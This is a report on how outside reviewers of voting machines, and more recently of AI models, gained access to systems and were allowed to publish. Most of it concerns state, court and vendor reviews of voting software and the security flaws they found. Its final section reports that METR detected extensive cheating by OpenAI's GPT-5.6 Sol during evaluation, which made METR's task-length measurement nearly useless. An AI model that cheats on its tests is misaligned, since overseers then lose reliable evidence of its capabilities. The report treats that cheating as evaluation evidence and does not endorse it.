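The reviewers withheld Appendix G because the possible defects it described could not have caused the undervotes. They did not describe it as proprietary or as a guide for attackers. But voters in Sarasota had good reason to care whether someone could connect them with their votes, even if this had nothing to do with the disputed race. If reviewers withhold whatever falls outside the question they were asked, a state can keep an awkward discovery private by asking a narrow enough question.

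A smaller problem was that the reviewers put part of their detailed answer to the outside study in Appendix F, which was private. They had written that their public report contained everything relevant to the undervotes, but the outside researchers could not check all the evidence behind its explanation.

The reviewers also published descriptions of several serious security flaws, which were relevant because the team could not absolutely rule out an attack as a cause. An attacker could use a doctored PEB to take over a machine, which could then infect other PEBs. In the team's first simulation, which assumed that officials assigned equipment to precincts at random, such a virus took four to six elections to spread through the county. Freedom to Tinker's *Sarasota Voting Machines Insecure* highlighted this part of the report and called the machines "terribly insecure".

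The reviewers explicitly refused to endorse or reject the iVotronic, but someone who read only the main conclusion could easily have thought that the state had found it safe. The reviewers also did not review the software inside the touchscreen's controller, although some voters had complained that screens responded slowly or not at all.

Rubin (2007), in *The FSU report on the ES&S iVotronic used in Sarasota County*, praised the work but pointed out that the team could analyse only the code that was supposed to be on the machines. The Department had partly dealt with this by extracting the software from six machines used in the election. The software matched a copy built by the federal testing authority, although six machines were a small sample of the hundreds in the county. California's reviewers had no such comparison.

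Yasinsac and colleagues also wrote that their findings were consistent with the ballot design being at fault but did not confirm it, although readers might have inferred it from the absence of a software fault. The race appeared on the same page as a much larger contest, and many voters may have missed it. In an informal test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, initial results suggested that people overlooked a two-candidate race 60 percent of the time when it shared a page with a long list of candidates for governor.

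### Florida's check on Diebold's repairs

On May 14, 2007, Florida commissioned another review from the same university laboratory, this time of Diebold software awaiting state certification. The ten reviewers included Bishop and Tadayoshi Kohno, a co-author of the 2003 study. Two others worked for the state's Division of Elections, so this team was less separate from the body that commissioned it than California's was.

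The state asked only whether Diebold had repaired flaws that earlier researchers had reported. Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues (2007), in *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software*, compiled a list of 126, of which 108 applied to the software they had:

| State of the flaw | Number | Share of the 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, corrected or mitigated | 40 | 37% |
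| Improved but still present | 31 | 29% |
| Not repaired | 37 | 34% |

Almost two-thirds of the known flaws therefore remained in some form. Some attempted repairs introduced new errors. In 2006, Wagner and colleagues suggested protecting AccuBasic programs with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. Diebold's newer scanner checked such a signature, but incorrectly.

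The scanner calculated a 160-bit fingerprint of the program on the card. It then cubed the signature and took the remainder after dividing by a public number, usually 2,048 bits long. The result should have matched the fingerprint, with zeros in all the other positions, but the scanner compared only the last 160 bits and ignored the rest. An attacker could therefore forge a signature without the secret key by finding a number whose cube ended in the right bits. Similarly, if a checker only required a cube to end in 3, anyone could offer 7, because 7 × 7 × 7 = 343.

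The reviewers could forge a signature for any program with an odd fingerprint, and could make a fingerprint odd by adding something harmless, such as a few spaces. They explained this publicly but left out how they found the number. A reader who knew some number theory could probably have worked it out, so the omission gave limited protection.

A more important omission was the new flaws that the reviewers noticed while checking the old ones. They discussed these in a confidential appendix titled "Non-Pertinent Flaws". A second appendix, "Proprietary Issues", was also confidential. Gardner and colleagues gave three possible reasons for withholding material: it was proprietary, it was irrelevant to the investigation, or it described an attack in detail. A county official who read the public report would have learned a lot about the known flaws, but nothing about the new ones except that they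 existed.

The state learned more than the public did, because the team demonstrated its attacks to election staff, according to SAIT Laboratory (2007), the university group that led the work. The Department of State published the report on its website with a letter from the Secretary of State to Diebold. Kim Alexander of the California Voter Foundation wrote that the researchers had recommended against certification, but the researchers themselves said they neither endorsed nor opposed it.

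Diebold also gave the team the private appendix to California's AccuBasic review. Although Bishop had helped write that review, the reviewers probably could not just use his copy. A private appendix can help later reviewers avoid repeating work, but these reviewers seem to have depended on the vendor to get it.

### Ohio's EVEREST study

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a much broader study called EVEREST. Between October 1 and December 7, 2007, three teams examined systems made by ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name of Diebold's voting business. According to *EVEREST* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007), a University of Pennsylvania team read ES&S's code, consultants from WebWise Security attacked ES&S's machines, and a Pennsylvania State University team did both kinds of work on the Hart and Premier systems.

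Ohio's reviewers concluded that all three vendors' systems had critical security failures and needed fundamental redesign. They also addressed an objection vendors had raised in California, where the reviewers had not considered local safeguards. Ohio asked its teams to judge, with help from two procedural experts, how far its election procedures reduced each danger. In many cases, the teams found no practical procedure that would be enough.

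On December 14, a week after receiving the reviewers' report, Brunner released it with her own executive report, *Project EVEREST* (2007). According to Government Technology, she said the results showed "the need for a fundamental change" in Ohio's election system. A notice on the front of the reviewers' report says it was released under the state's public records law and warns that tampering with an election may be a felony.

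Ohio's reviewers left their private chapters out of the public version but kept their titles in its table of contents. These chapters take up about 32 of more than 310 pages. Most of their headings repeat those of the public findings, so readers can see which flaws have a private supplement. The reviewers said the confidential version added references to the vendors' code but no substantive technical insight. Ohio therefore withheld much less than Florida, where whole findings were private.

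### Did Ohio confirm California's findings?

None of the six Penn State reviewers had read Hart's or Diebold's code for California. One of them, Hursti, had already publicly criticized Diebold's machines. The state asked the team to check flaws that others had reported and to look for new ones, and McDaniel and colleagues put the two sets of results in separate chapters. They list 49 Premier issues and 36 Hart issues under "issue confirmation", and 48 Premier issues and 27 Hart issues under "new issues". These are counts of headings, so they do not show how serious the issues were or how thoroughly the team tested each one.

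Several entries correspond closely to what California had reported:

| California's finding in 2007 | Ohio's entry under "issue confirmation" | Related new issue in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold's touchscreen stored votes in order, with the time | The same flaw, in two entries | The scanner's ballot box also let someone reconstruct the order of votes |
| Hart used one cryptographic key for a whole county | The same flaw | The software might record keys in a debugging file |
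| Anyone who reached the connections on Hart's machines could use them | Accessible connections on three types of machine | Open connections on two machines allowed someone to erase votes and logs |
| A device could make Hart's system issue extra voting codes | The same attack | The poll worker's console could rapidly create unlimited codes |

Hart had disputed the attack in the last row because, it argued, a printout would alert a poll worker. Ohio's entries support California's claim that an attacker could generate the codes, but they do not settle whether a poll worker would notice.

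Of the 48 new Premier issues, 33 were in four components that Ohio's reviewers describe as previously unreviewed. The components included an electronic list of voters and a program meant to protect the central computer. This supports the warning from California's code teams that reviewing part of a system reveals little about the rest.

Ohio also extended Florida's work on ES&S. The Sarasota reviewers had found flaws that could let a virus spread, but had decided not to build one. Ohio's reviewers list 11 "successful attack scenarios" against ES&S's system, including a virus that could compromise the entire election process. They also report publicly that the machine did not shuffle its audit data well enough. This flaw may overlap with the possible defects in vote anonymity that Florida had kept in Appendix G.

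This was the closest thing to replication, but the Penn State team knew from earlier reports where to look. Its agreement with those reports is therefore strong evidence that the flaws existed, but weaker evidence that an attacker would have found them without help. Ohio did not examine Sequoia's system, so its work could not confirm California's findings about that vendor. The ES&S teams were also less independent of California's review, because their leaders, Blaze and Giovanni Vigna, had both worked on the Sequoia part of it.

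### Which terms recur?

| | California AccuBasic, 2006 | California Top-to-Bottom, 2007 | Florida Sarasota, 2007 | Florida Diebold, 2007 | Ohio EVEREST, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who commissioned it** | Secretary of State's office | Secretary of State | Department of State | Department of State | Secretary of State |
| **What compelled access** | Probably the state's certification power | Certification law | Law on filing and reviewing software | Diebold's application for certification | Unclear |
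| **Who decided what to publish** | Reviewers divided the text; the state's role is unclear | Reviewers divided the text; the state released it | Reviewers divided the text under the state's terms | Reviewers divided the text under the state's terms | The state released a public version without the private chapters |
| **What was private, and why** | Exact location and use of each bug: proprietary, security | Code details: proprietary, security | Three appendices: proprietary, irrelevant | Two appendices: proprietary, irrelevant, security | Chapters with references to vendors' code: proprietary |
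| **Publication deadline** | None known | Reviewers free to speak after 45 days | None known | None known | None known |

In every case, a state authority ordered the review and the public version left out proprietary details. No vendor appears to have had a veto over the text. The reviewers usually decided whether a detail went in the public report or the annex, which let them write a public report that made sense on its own.

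These similarities exist partly because a few people worked on several of the reviews, so the states did not each arrive at the same terms independently. Bishop took part in four of the five reviews and Wagner in three, and they could take a format that had worked in one state to the next.

Florida is the clearest exception because it withheld whole findings as irrelevant, whereas proprietary and security concerns mostly led to the removal of details such as line numbers and attack instructions. California's reviewers had no comparable rule against publishing an unexpected flaw.

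As far as the known terms show, only California's 2007 contract set a date after which reviewers could speak. Both Florida reports and Ohio's still came out within a week of completion. Officials had reasons to publish at least two of them. The Sarasota report cleared software that Florida had allowed its counties to use, and Brunner cited Ohio's results in calling for change. If Florida or Ohio had withheld an unwelcome report, its reviewers might have had no set date after which they could describe it themselves.

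## What happened when a court or the vendor controlled publication?

The officials who ordered the state reviews also published them, and California released its 2007 code reports within two weeks of receiving them. In four later cases, a judge or a vendor had some control over what reviewers could publish. Two reviewers waited almost two years to describe flaws in machines that nearly all in-person voters in Georgia had to use.

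### New Jersey: the vendor's warning

Most New Jersey counties used the AVC Advantage, a Sequoia voting machine that kept no paper record of individual votes. In 2004, Penny Venetis of Rutgers Law School sued the state on behalf of a group of plaintiffs, who argued that paperless machines were illegal and unconstitutional because nobody could check that they counted every vote.

New Jersey maintained that its voting machines were completely accurate until the presidential primary of February 5, 2008. *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*, by Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, reports that at least 37 machines that day recorded more votes in a party's primary than there were voters in it. The machines were in at least eight counties, and only a software bug could explain the discrepancy.

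The association of New Jersey's county clerks asked Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist, to find the cause. On March 14, before he had received a machine, Sequoia's head of compliance emailed him and his colleague Andrew Appel to warn that a county would violate its licensing agreement by handing one over. The email, which Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia* (2008) reproduces, also said that Sequoia had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis" and would act against publication of its software, the software's behavior, or reports about either.

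Sequoia also threatened the Union County clerk, Joanne Rajoppi, with legal action if she gave Felten a machine, according to *PU professor lands in the eye of state's voting machine storm*. eWeek's *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure* reports that the company called such agreements standard practice in the technology industry. Hall had found contract terms of this kind the year before, and Sequoia used one to stop officials from investigating a discrepancy in their own election.

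A commenter on the email, apparently a member of California's Top-to-Bottom Review, wrote that the California reviewers had expected similar threats. The commenter said the University of California had employed all the reviewers so that the state could shield them if a vendor sued. The comment is weak evidence because it is unsigned, but it suggests another reason why California worked through the university.

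### New Jersey: the court's terms

Unlike the clerks, the plaintiffs could use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. They issued one in March, and Judge Linda Feinberg enforced it by ordering the state to give their experts machines, source code and manuals, regardless of what the counties had agreed with Sequoia.

The judge first proposed that Appel briefly visit a warehouse. The plaintiffs explained that the work needed a team, a laboratory and months. Appel (2008) assured the court in a sworn statement that his team would examine everything "under the most confidential conditions". Sequoia objected that its code contained trade secrets, and the judge let the company join the case solely to defend them.

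On June 20, the court issued a protective order, which is an NDA that a court imposes and can enforce. It let up to nine computer scientists work for 30 days in a room at State Police headquarters. They could connect their computers to each other but not to the internet, and could bring files in on memory sticks but not take any out. Thirty days after delivering their report, they could publish it, but not the source code.

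The lawyers had argued at length over the experts' right to publish. In Princeton CITP's *Judge Suppresses Report on Voting Machine Security* (2008), Appel explains that the experts would not examine the machines without it. They could insist on this because the plaintiffs needed them, and all six who took part worked without pay. Appel and colleagues write that the final terms "equally dissatisfied all the parties".

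The team found that an attacker could replace the machine's vote-counting program in seven minutes by swapping one memory chip. It traced the odd primary totals to two programming errors by Sequoia. The team received about 38,000 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. At the 100 lines an hour that California's Sequoia team assumed, six people could read all of it in about eight working days, although almost a third was in a low-level language that is slower to read. Despite the court's orders, the team never obtained the full code for the machine's second computer, which handled audio ballots.

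### New Jersey: the trade secret claim

Appel delivered the report on September 2, so he could expect to publish it on October 2. On September 24, Judge Feinberg told the plaintiffs "with great reluctance" not to release it or discuss its conclusions. Appel, the plaintiffs' witness, accused Sequoia's lawyer of grossly mischaracterizing the report and objected that the judge had restricted speech without written argument from either side.

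The presidential election was less than six weeks away. State legislators had asked to read the report but could not. Voters who distrusted the machines could still request an absentee ballot, which officials counted with optical scanners, but they had to decide without knowing what the experts had found.

Sequoia filed a motion claiming that the report revealed trade secrets and asked the judge to remove many paragraphs. She removed four paragraphs and six appendices until she could hold a full hearing, and she encouraged the team to publish the rest. The team did so on October 17, eighteen days before the election.

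The contents page of Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues (2008), in *Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine*, still lists the titles of the missing appendices:

| Appendix | Subject | Who might have used the details |
|---|---|---|
| B | An overflow error in messages from the second computer | An attacker |
| C | The bug that disenfranchised some primary voters | Voters and election officials |
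| D | How someone could put stored ballots back in order and identify voters | An attacker |
| E | How the code violated federal programming guidelines | Regulators |
| F | A way to install fraudulent software | An attacker |
| G | How to defeat the security of technicians' cartridges | An attacker |

The last column is a judgment based only on the titles. Several of these details could have helped an attacker, but Sequoia's legal claim was about trade secrets, and a list of broken guidelines seems of little use to a competitor. The explanation of the primary bug mattered most to the officials who had asked Felten about it eight months earlier. The public report still described the bug in its main text, so the officials lost only the technical details.

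Sequoia's claim kept the redacted passages out of the public report for two years, until the court held a hearing on them. On October 5, 2010, Judge Feinberg allowed Appel to release the whole report. Appel took this as complete vindication (Princeton CITP, 2010).

The trial ran from January to May 2009, and the court mostly rejected the plaintiffs' claims but set extra requirements for continued use of the machines, according to LexisNexis' *Gusciora v. McGreevey*. The plaintiffs appealed in October 2011.

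The early release did allow one useful exchange. New Jersey responded to the report by adding new seals meant to show tampering, and the team tested those too. In December 2008 Appel published the post "Security Seals on AVC Advantage Voting Machines are Easily Defeated", which Princeton University's *NJ Voting Machines Lawsuit* lists. If the report had stayed secret until the 2010 hearing, the state could have presented the seals as a solution with much less public challenge.

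### Georgia: a report under seal

Georgia used Diebold's paperless touchscreens until the end of 2019, when Judge Amy Totenberg's order to replace them took effect. The state chose Dominion Voting Systems' ImageCast X, a ballot-marking device. Voters make their selections on a tablet computer, which then prints a ballot with those selections in small text and in a QR code. A separate scanner reads only the QR code to count the votes.

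The voters and activists who had challenged the old machines continued their lawsuit, *Curling v. Raffensperger*, against the new ones. In September 2020 the court let them test the equipment under a protective order and continuous video monitoring. They commissioned J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, who had worked on California's review, and Drew Springall of Auburn University. Halderman (2023) describes about 12 person-weeks of work on one ballot-marking device and one scanner.

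The most serious flaw was in how the machines loaded ballots. Before each election, county workers prepare a file that lists the contests and candidates, then use USB sticks to copy it from a central computer to every machine. The file is an archive, which packs several files together and records where each should go. The ImageCast X did not check those destinations properly. An attacker who altered the archive could make the machine overwrite its own software, and could therefore infect every machine in a county by breaking in at one county office. California's reviewers had warned in 2007 of the same kind of spread.

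Halderman filed the report on July 1, 2021, and the court kept it under seal, which meant that only people the judge had approved could read it. At first these were the lawyers in the case and the expert witnesses, as Election Law Blog's *Jessica Huseman Votebeat column* explains. The judge then widened access in stages:

| Date | Who learned of the findings | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2021 | Lawyers for Georgia's Secretary of State | 0 |
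| December 2021 | Dominion | About 5 months |
| February 2022 | The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | About 7 months |
| June 3, 2022 | The public, through a short CISA advisory | 337 |
| June 14, 2023 | The public, through the report itself with a few redactions | 713 |

Dominion could not start repairs until it knew what was wrong, so the five months before it received the report could only have helped an attacker. Dominion was not a party to the lawsuit, which may partly explain the delay.

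### What the federal advisory added

CISA's advisory *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) lists nine flaws in voting equipment that several states used. It credits Halderman and Springall and recommends precautions such as sealing the machines and auditing the readable text on the ballots. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election, but it wrote that officials should reduce the risks "as soon as possible".

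The advisory describes each flaw in only a few sentences. That was enough for an election office to know what to do, but Halderman complains that it gave outsiders little help in understanding why a precaution mattered or which to take first. Parts of 16 other states used the machine, so officials there had an interest in those details. The EAC, the federal commission that certifies voting systems, added that similar flaws might exist in other versions and other manufacturers' products (EAC 2022).

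An advisory of this kind is still a useful compromise. An agency with no stake in the lawsuit had confirmed the flaws, so the public no longer had to choose between Halderman's word and the state's. New Jersey's voters had no such confirmation during the weeks when Appel could not speak.

### Why the report stayed sealed

Judge Totenberg sealed the report out of concern that someone could use it to hack an election, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The state once asked her to unseal it to clear up public confusion. She answered that she was unhappy about "the course of political treatment of the report" and would not release it before seeing the proposed redactions. The general nature of Halderman's findings was already public, but voters could not read the report that the two sides were arguing about.

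On May 12, 2023, a group of computer security experts asked the court to release the Halderman report. In *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (Freedom to Tinker, 2023), they argued that secrecy harms users once a vendor has had reasonable time to repair a flaw. By June the plaintiffs, the state, Dominion and CISA had all asked for release. The court agreed, with narrow redactions that Halderman and Springall had proposed.

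The seal may have done some good, because a release in July 2021 would have given attackers a detailed guide while no repair existed. Dominion's corrected software received federal certification on March 16, 2023, about three months before the full details came out.

But two facts weaken this defense. In early 2021, before Halderman filed his report, unauthorized people copied Georgia's ImageCast X software from at least one county and distributed it widely, so anyone with a copy could look for the flaws directly. Georgia also announced that it would not install the corrected software until after the 2024 presidential election, which meant that two years of secrecy did not lead to a prompt repair in the state the judge was trying to protect. Halderman and Springall had no access to the new version and could not check whether the repairs worked.

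### Dominion's answer from MITRE

In March 2022, while the report was still under seal, Dominion hired MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the federal government, to respond to it. The plaintiffs later accused Dominion of violating the protective order by giving MITRE the report for Dominion's own business purposes. If they were right, Dominion was able to use the report to reassure customers while its authors could not publish a reply.

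In its *Independent Technical Review* (2022), MITRE assumed that the attacks were technically valid, because it had no access to Georgia's equipment, and assessed whether anyone could carry them out in a real election. It judged all six attacks it considered "operationally infeasible". Five would each affect one device at a time. The sixth, through the file that lists the contests, could spread widely, but MITRE thought the controls on Dominion's hardware and software would prevent it. MITRE also expected an audit of the readable text to expose attacks that changed only the QR code.

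MITRE's main conclusion depends on a condition given in a footnote, which says the assessment "assumes strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's equipment and software. The conclusion is therefore little evidence about a county that fails to control access. Halderman calls the assumption "ridiculous". He points to the stolen software and to a memo about another lapse, in which a new election director in Coffee County described finding the equipment in a room with a leaking roof and an unlocked outside door.

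He also has a good answer on audits. Georgia required a thorough audit of only one contest every two years, so most contests would have had no such check. An attacker could also change both the text and the QR code, much as the Sequoia red team's software in California falsified the paper record. Only voters who read their printouts would then notice. In a mock election that Halderman ran with machines altered to change one vote on every ballot, about 6 percent of voters reported the error.

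More than 25 security experts wrote to MITRE's chief executive in June 2023 and urged him to retract the review. They objected on technical grounds and because a state could cite the review as a reason to delay repairs. On the day both documents became public, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023) claimed that MITRE "confirms that Georgia's election infrastructure is secured by the toughest safeguards", although MITRE had assumed the safeguards were effective and had not tested any.

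MITRE's question was still reasonable. CISA also wrote that an attacker would need physical access to a machine, access to the county's central computer, or a chance to alter files on their way to the machines. *Setting the Election Security Record Straight*, from Georgia's Secretary of State, repeats the California vendors' complaint about laboratory access and calls the risks "theoretical and imaginary". Settling the question would have required testing the counties' safeguards, as Ohio had at least tried to assess its own. MITRE could not do that because it worked for the vendor and did not have the equipment.

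### Switzerland: terms that the vendor wrote

Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered an internet voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Federal rules required Swiss Post to let the public examine the code of a new version. In February 2019 it let anyone download the code after registering and accepting an access agreement.

Under the agreement, a researcher who found a flaw had to report it to Swiss Post and Scytl and wait 45 days after the last communication about it before publishing. Each new exchange restarted the count, whereas California's 45 days had run from the delivery of the final report. Several cryptographers objected that the code was not really public if only people bound by the owner's conditions could discuss it, and some refused to sign.

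Somebody soon put a copy of the code online. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, who had not accepted the agreement, studied the leaked copy and disclosed a serious flaw on March 12, about five weeks after the code first became available.

It concerned the step that separates votes from voters. Several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the votes, and each must prove that it has not changed any. For this proof, the server first commits to certain numbers by publishing a value for each one that hides the number but should prevent the server from changing it later. In the simplest version, the commitment to a number *m* is *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is random.

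This works only if the server does not know the power *x* for which *h* = *g*^*x*. The commitment equals *g* raised to the power *m* + *xr*, so a server that knows *x* can change *m* and adjust *r* to keep the commitment the same. If *x* is 2, for example, *m* = 3 and *r* = 5 give a power of 13, and so do *m* = 7 and *r* = 3. Swiss Post's system provided no proof that a server had chosen its public values without knowing how they were related. A corrupt server could therefore replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

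Swiss Post acknowledged the error and said Scytl had corrected it. Swiss Post also argued that an attacker would have needed control of its secured servers and help from insiders. This was true, but the proof existed so that voters would not have to trust those insiders. Two other cryptographers, Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines, had independently found the same flaw, which suggests that a capable attacker could have found it too.

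Further flaws emerged within weeks. One affected the version that four cantons were already using, and at the end of March Swiss Post withdrew that version from the national votes of May 19. If Lewis and her colleagues had accepted the agreement and first reported their discovery on March 12, they could have published it on April 26 at the earliest. Any further exchange after early April would have delayed publication until after the vote.

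The researchers' refusal also left them with no formal right to ask Swiss Post for missing documents or help, and exposed them to a legal risk that many specialists would avoid. A system that depends on leaks will therefore get fewer reviewers than one with fair terms.

Swiss Post abandoned the old system in July 2019. When it started publishing its successor's code in 2021, it let people read the code without registering and publish what they found, and it offered rewards for reporting flaws. The Swiss government also commissioned its own experts to examine the new system and published their reports. Swiss Post had learned that strict terms did not keep the flaws secret, and it needed the confidence of the people who had refused those terms.

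### Voatz: a critical audit that the vendor paid for

Voatz, an American company, made a smartphone voting app that several states and counties had tried in real elections, often with money from Tusk Philanthropies. In December 2019, Voatz and Tusk hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to examine the system, although nothing required Voatz to share its code.

Trail of Bits received more than 168,000 lines of it. Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* lists 79 findings, of which about a third were of high severity. They included faulty cryptography and passwords within reach of Voatz's developers. Voatz then attempted repairs, and Trail of Bits checked the 48 technical findings again on February 26, 2020:

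| State of the finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 8 | 17% |
| Partly repaired | 6 | 13% |
| Not repaired | 34 | 71% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Trail of Bits published everything the following month, including the list of unrepaired flaws and Voatz's plans for them.

Voatz's decision to pay for this audit and let the public read it is surprising. Trail of Bits does not explain the company's motives, but the circumstances suggest some. Five members of Congress had written to Voatz about reports of serious vulnerabilities. Earlier assessments had not ended the doubts, including one by an organization that employed no security experts. A favorable summary of another private audit would probably not have persuaded anyone. Tusk, a charity that had paid for public elections on the app, was also a client and had its own reputation to protect.

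The vendor also benefits from an arrangement like this, because it chooses a reviewer it considers competent, can start repairs before publication, and can show that it has nothing left to hide. These advantages are greatest for a small company that still has to win customers. Sequoia's machines were already in almost every New Jersey county, so it had less to gain from a candid report.

Secrecy became even less valuable during the audit, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published flaws in the app in February 2020. They had found the flaws without Voatz's help and reported them through CISA. Voatz issued a rebuttal, but its own auditors then confirmed the problems. Their confirmation is the best evidence that they did not soften their results because Voatz was paying them.

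The arrangement had weaknesses that publication could not fix. Voatz never supplied the code for some parts of its system, including the portal for auditing elections, and did not give the auditors a working copy on which to test attacks. Trail of Bits believed other flaws remained. A reviewer with a court order could have gone back to the judge for missing material, as Appel's team did, though that team still did not get everything. Trail of Bits recommended that election officials, rather than vendors, pay for public reviews.

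### How long did the public wait?

The delays in the next table are not all measured from the same event, because Swiss Post's critics had no report to deliver and it is unclear when Trail of Bits finished its report.

| | New Jersey | Georgia | Swiss Post, 2019 | Voatz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who commissioned the work** | Plaintiffs | Plaintiffs | Nobody | Voatz and Tusk |
| **What compelled access** | Subpoena and court order | Court order | Nothing; the code had leaked | Nothing; Voatz agreed |
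| **Who controlled publication** | The judge, after an order that allowed it | The judge | Swiss Post influenced the timing for those who signed; the critics had not | Probably the clients and Trail of Bits, by agreement |
| **What stayed private, and why** | Four paragraphs and six appendices: alleged trade secrets | The whole report, later a few details: security | Nothing known | Nothing known |
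| **Deadline** | 30 days after delivery | None known | 45 days after the last exchange, for those who signed | None known |
| **Wait for a detailed account** | 45 days | 713 days | About five weeks from the release of the code | About two weeks from the check on repairs |
| **Wait for the full text** | 763 days | Some redactions remained | The same | The same |

Both judges could compel access that no vendor would have granted, and both took much longer than California to let the public read everything. A publication deadline probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. New Jersey's experts had secured a publication date before they examined the machines, so when Sequoia objected, it had to argue for exceptions. The judge released nearly all of the report 15 days after her own deadline. The Georgia case apparently had no such date, and the plaintiffs had to persuade the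 judge to release anything.

The deadline can't explain the whole difference. Judge Totenberg ruled in the years after the 2020 election, when false claims about Dominion's machines were widespread and a technical report could easily feed them. The flaw in Georgia could also let an attack spread from one computer to a whole county, and for most of the period no certified repair existed. Under a 30-day clause, she might still have postponed the release, but she would have had to give a reason for each delay, and Dominion might have received the report in weeks instead of months.

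## What may outside reviewers of AI evaluations see and publish today?

Outside reviewers can now see much of what AI developers keep from the public, including unreleased models, incident records and unredacted risk reports. Developers usually grant this access voluntarily, under contracts that let them approve or redact what the reviewers publish. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up its veto over what one group of reviewers publishes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to narrower terms with four groups in November.

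Much of the evidence about these terms comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and assesses the risks they pose. METR usually explains at the start of a published review what it saw and who had to approve the text.

### What developers and reviewers withhold

The two grounds for secrecy in voting software, trade secrets and security, also explain most of the secrecy around AI evaluations. Test questions are an exception:

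| Withheld material | Usual reason | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system | Readers could follow them | Security |
| Details of how a developer monitors its models | Someone could use them to avoid detection | Security |
| A model's internal design and training methods | A competitor could copy them | Commercial |
| Long extracts from a model's written reasoning | A competitor could learn how the developer trained the model, or imitate it | Mainly commercial |
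| Test questions, prompts and scoring methods | A developer could train a model on them, even by accident, and make its score meaningless | Neither |

A model's chain of thought is the text it produces while working out what to do. Reviewers value it because it may show that the model identified its own behavior as cheating. Developers often treat it as proprietary, so a reviewer's best evidence can be the hardest to publish.

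Reviewers may want to keep their test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. Both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a protected part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The trial showed that two parties can run a test without sharing their secrets. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

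Developers also have some reason to worry about how well reviewers protect what they learn. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information.

### OpenAI's standard terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers sign NDAs. They may use their work in academic publications if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

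The contract's definition of confidential information includes unreleased models, everything they produce, and any work the tester creates with them. A tester's own findings about an unreleased model are therefore confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. The terms of the contract are also confidential, so a tester who objected to them would need permission to explain why.

Another extract is less restrictive. It ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish what they learn from the public version of a model. The extracts use different names for the parties, so they may come from different contracts, and it is unclear how many testers have the two-year limit. Even two years is a long time to wait for an evaluation of an AI model, whereas California's voting reviewers were free to speak after 45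 days.

OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is useful because a tester can misunderstand how a model works, but it also lets OpenAI object to a draft that contains no secrets. The company offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

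Three METR reviews give some idea of how OpenAI has used these powers. One concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method rather than repeat the work.

OpenAI limited this review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR (2025) reports receiving an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight as implemented and another as partly addressed, which may account for the difference.

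That recommendation asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High", a level its safety rules treat as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR's draft post compared OpenAI's published paper with the paper's earlier draft on this subject. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers unpublished drafts confidential.

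METR complied and says that its conclusions did not change. The comparison seems unlikely to have helped an attacker or to have been much use to a competitor. Readers know about the deletion only because METR disclosed it in a footnote. The deleted passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met.

METR's report on GPT-5 went through the same process. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in an online comment. They were details of a checklist OpenAI had completed about its safety practices, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

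In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions, and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). The two sides informally understood that this check would cover confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

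OpenAI did approve some unflattering results. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made METR's main measurement almost useless. This measurement estimates the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

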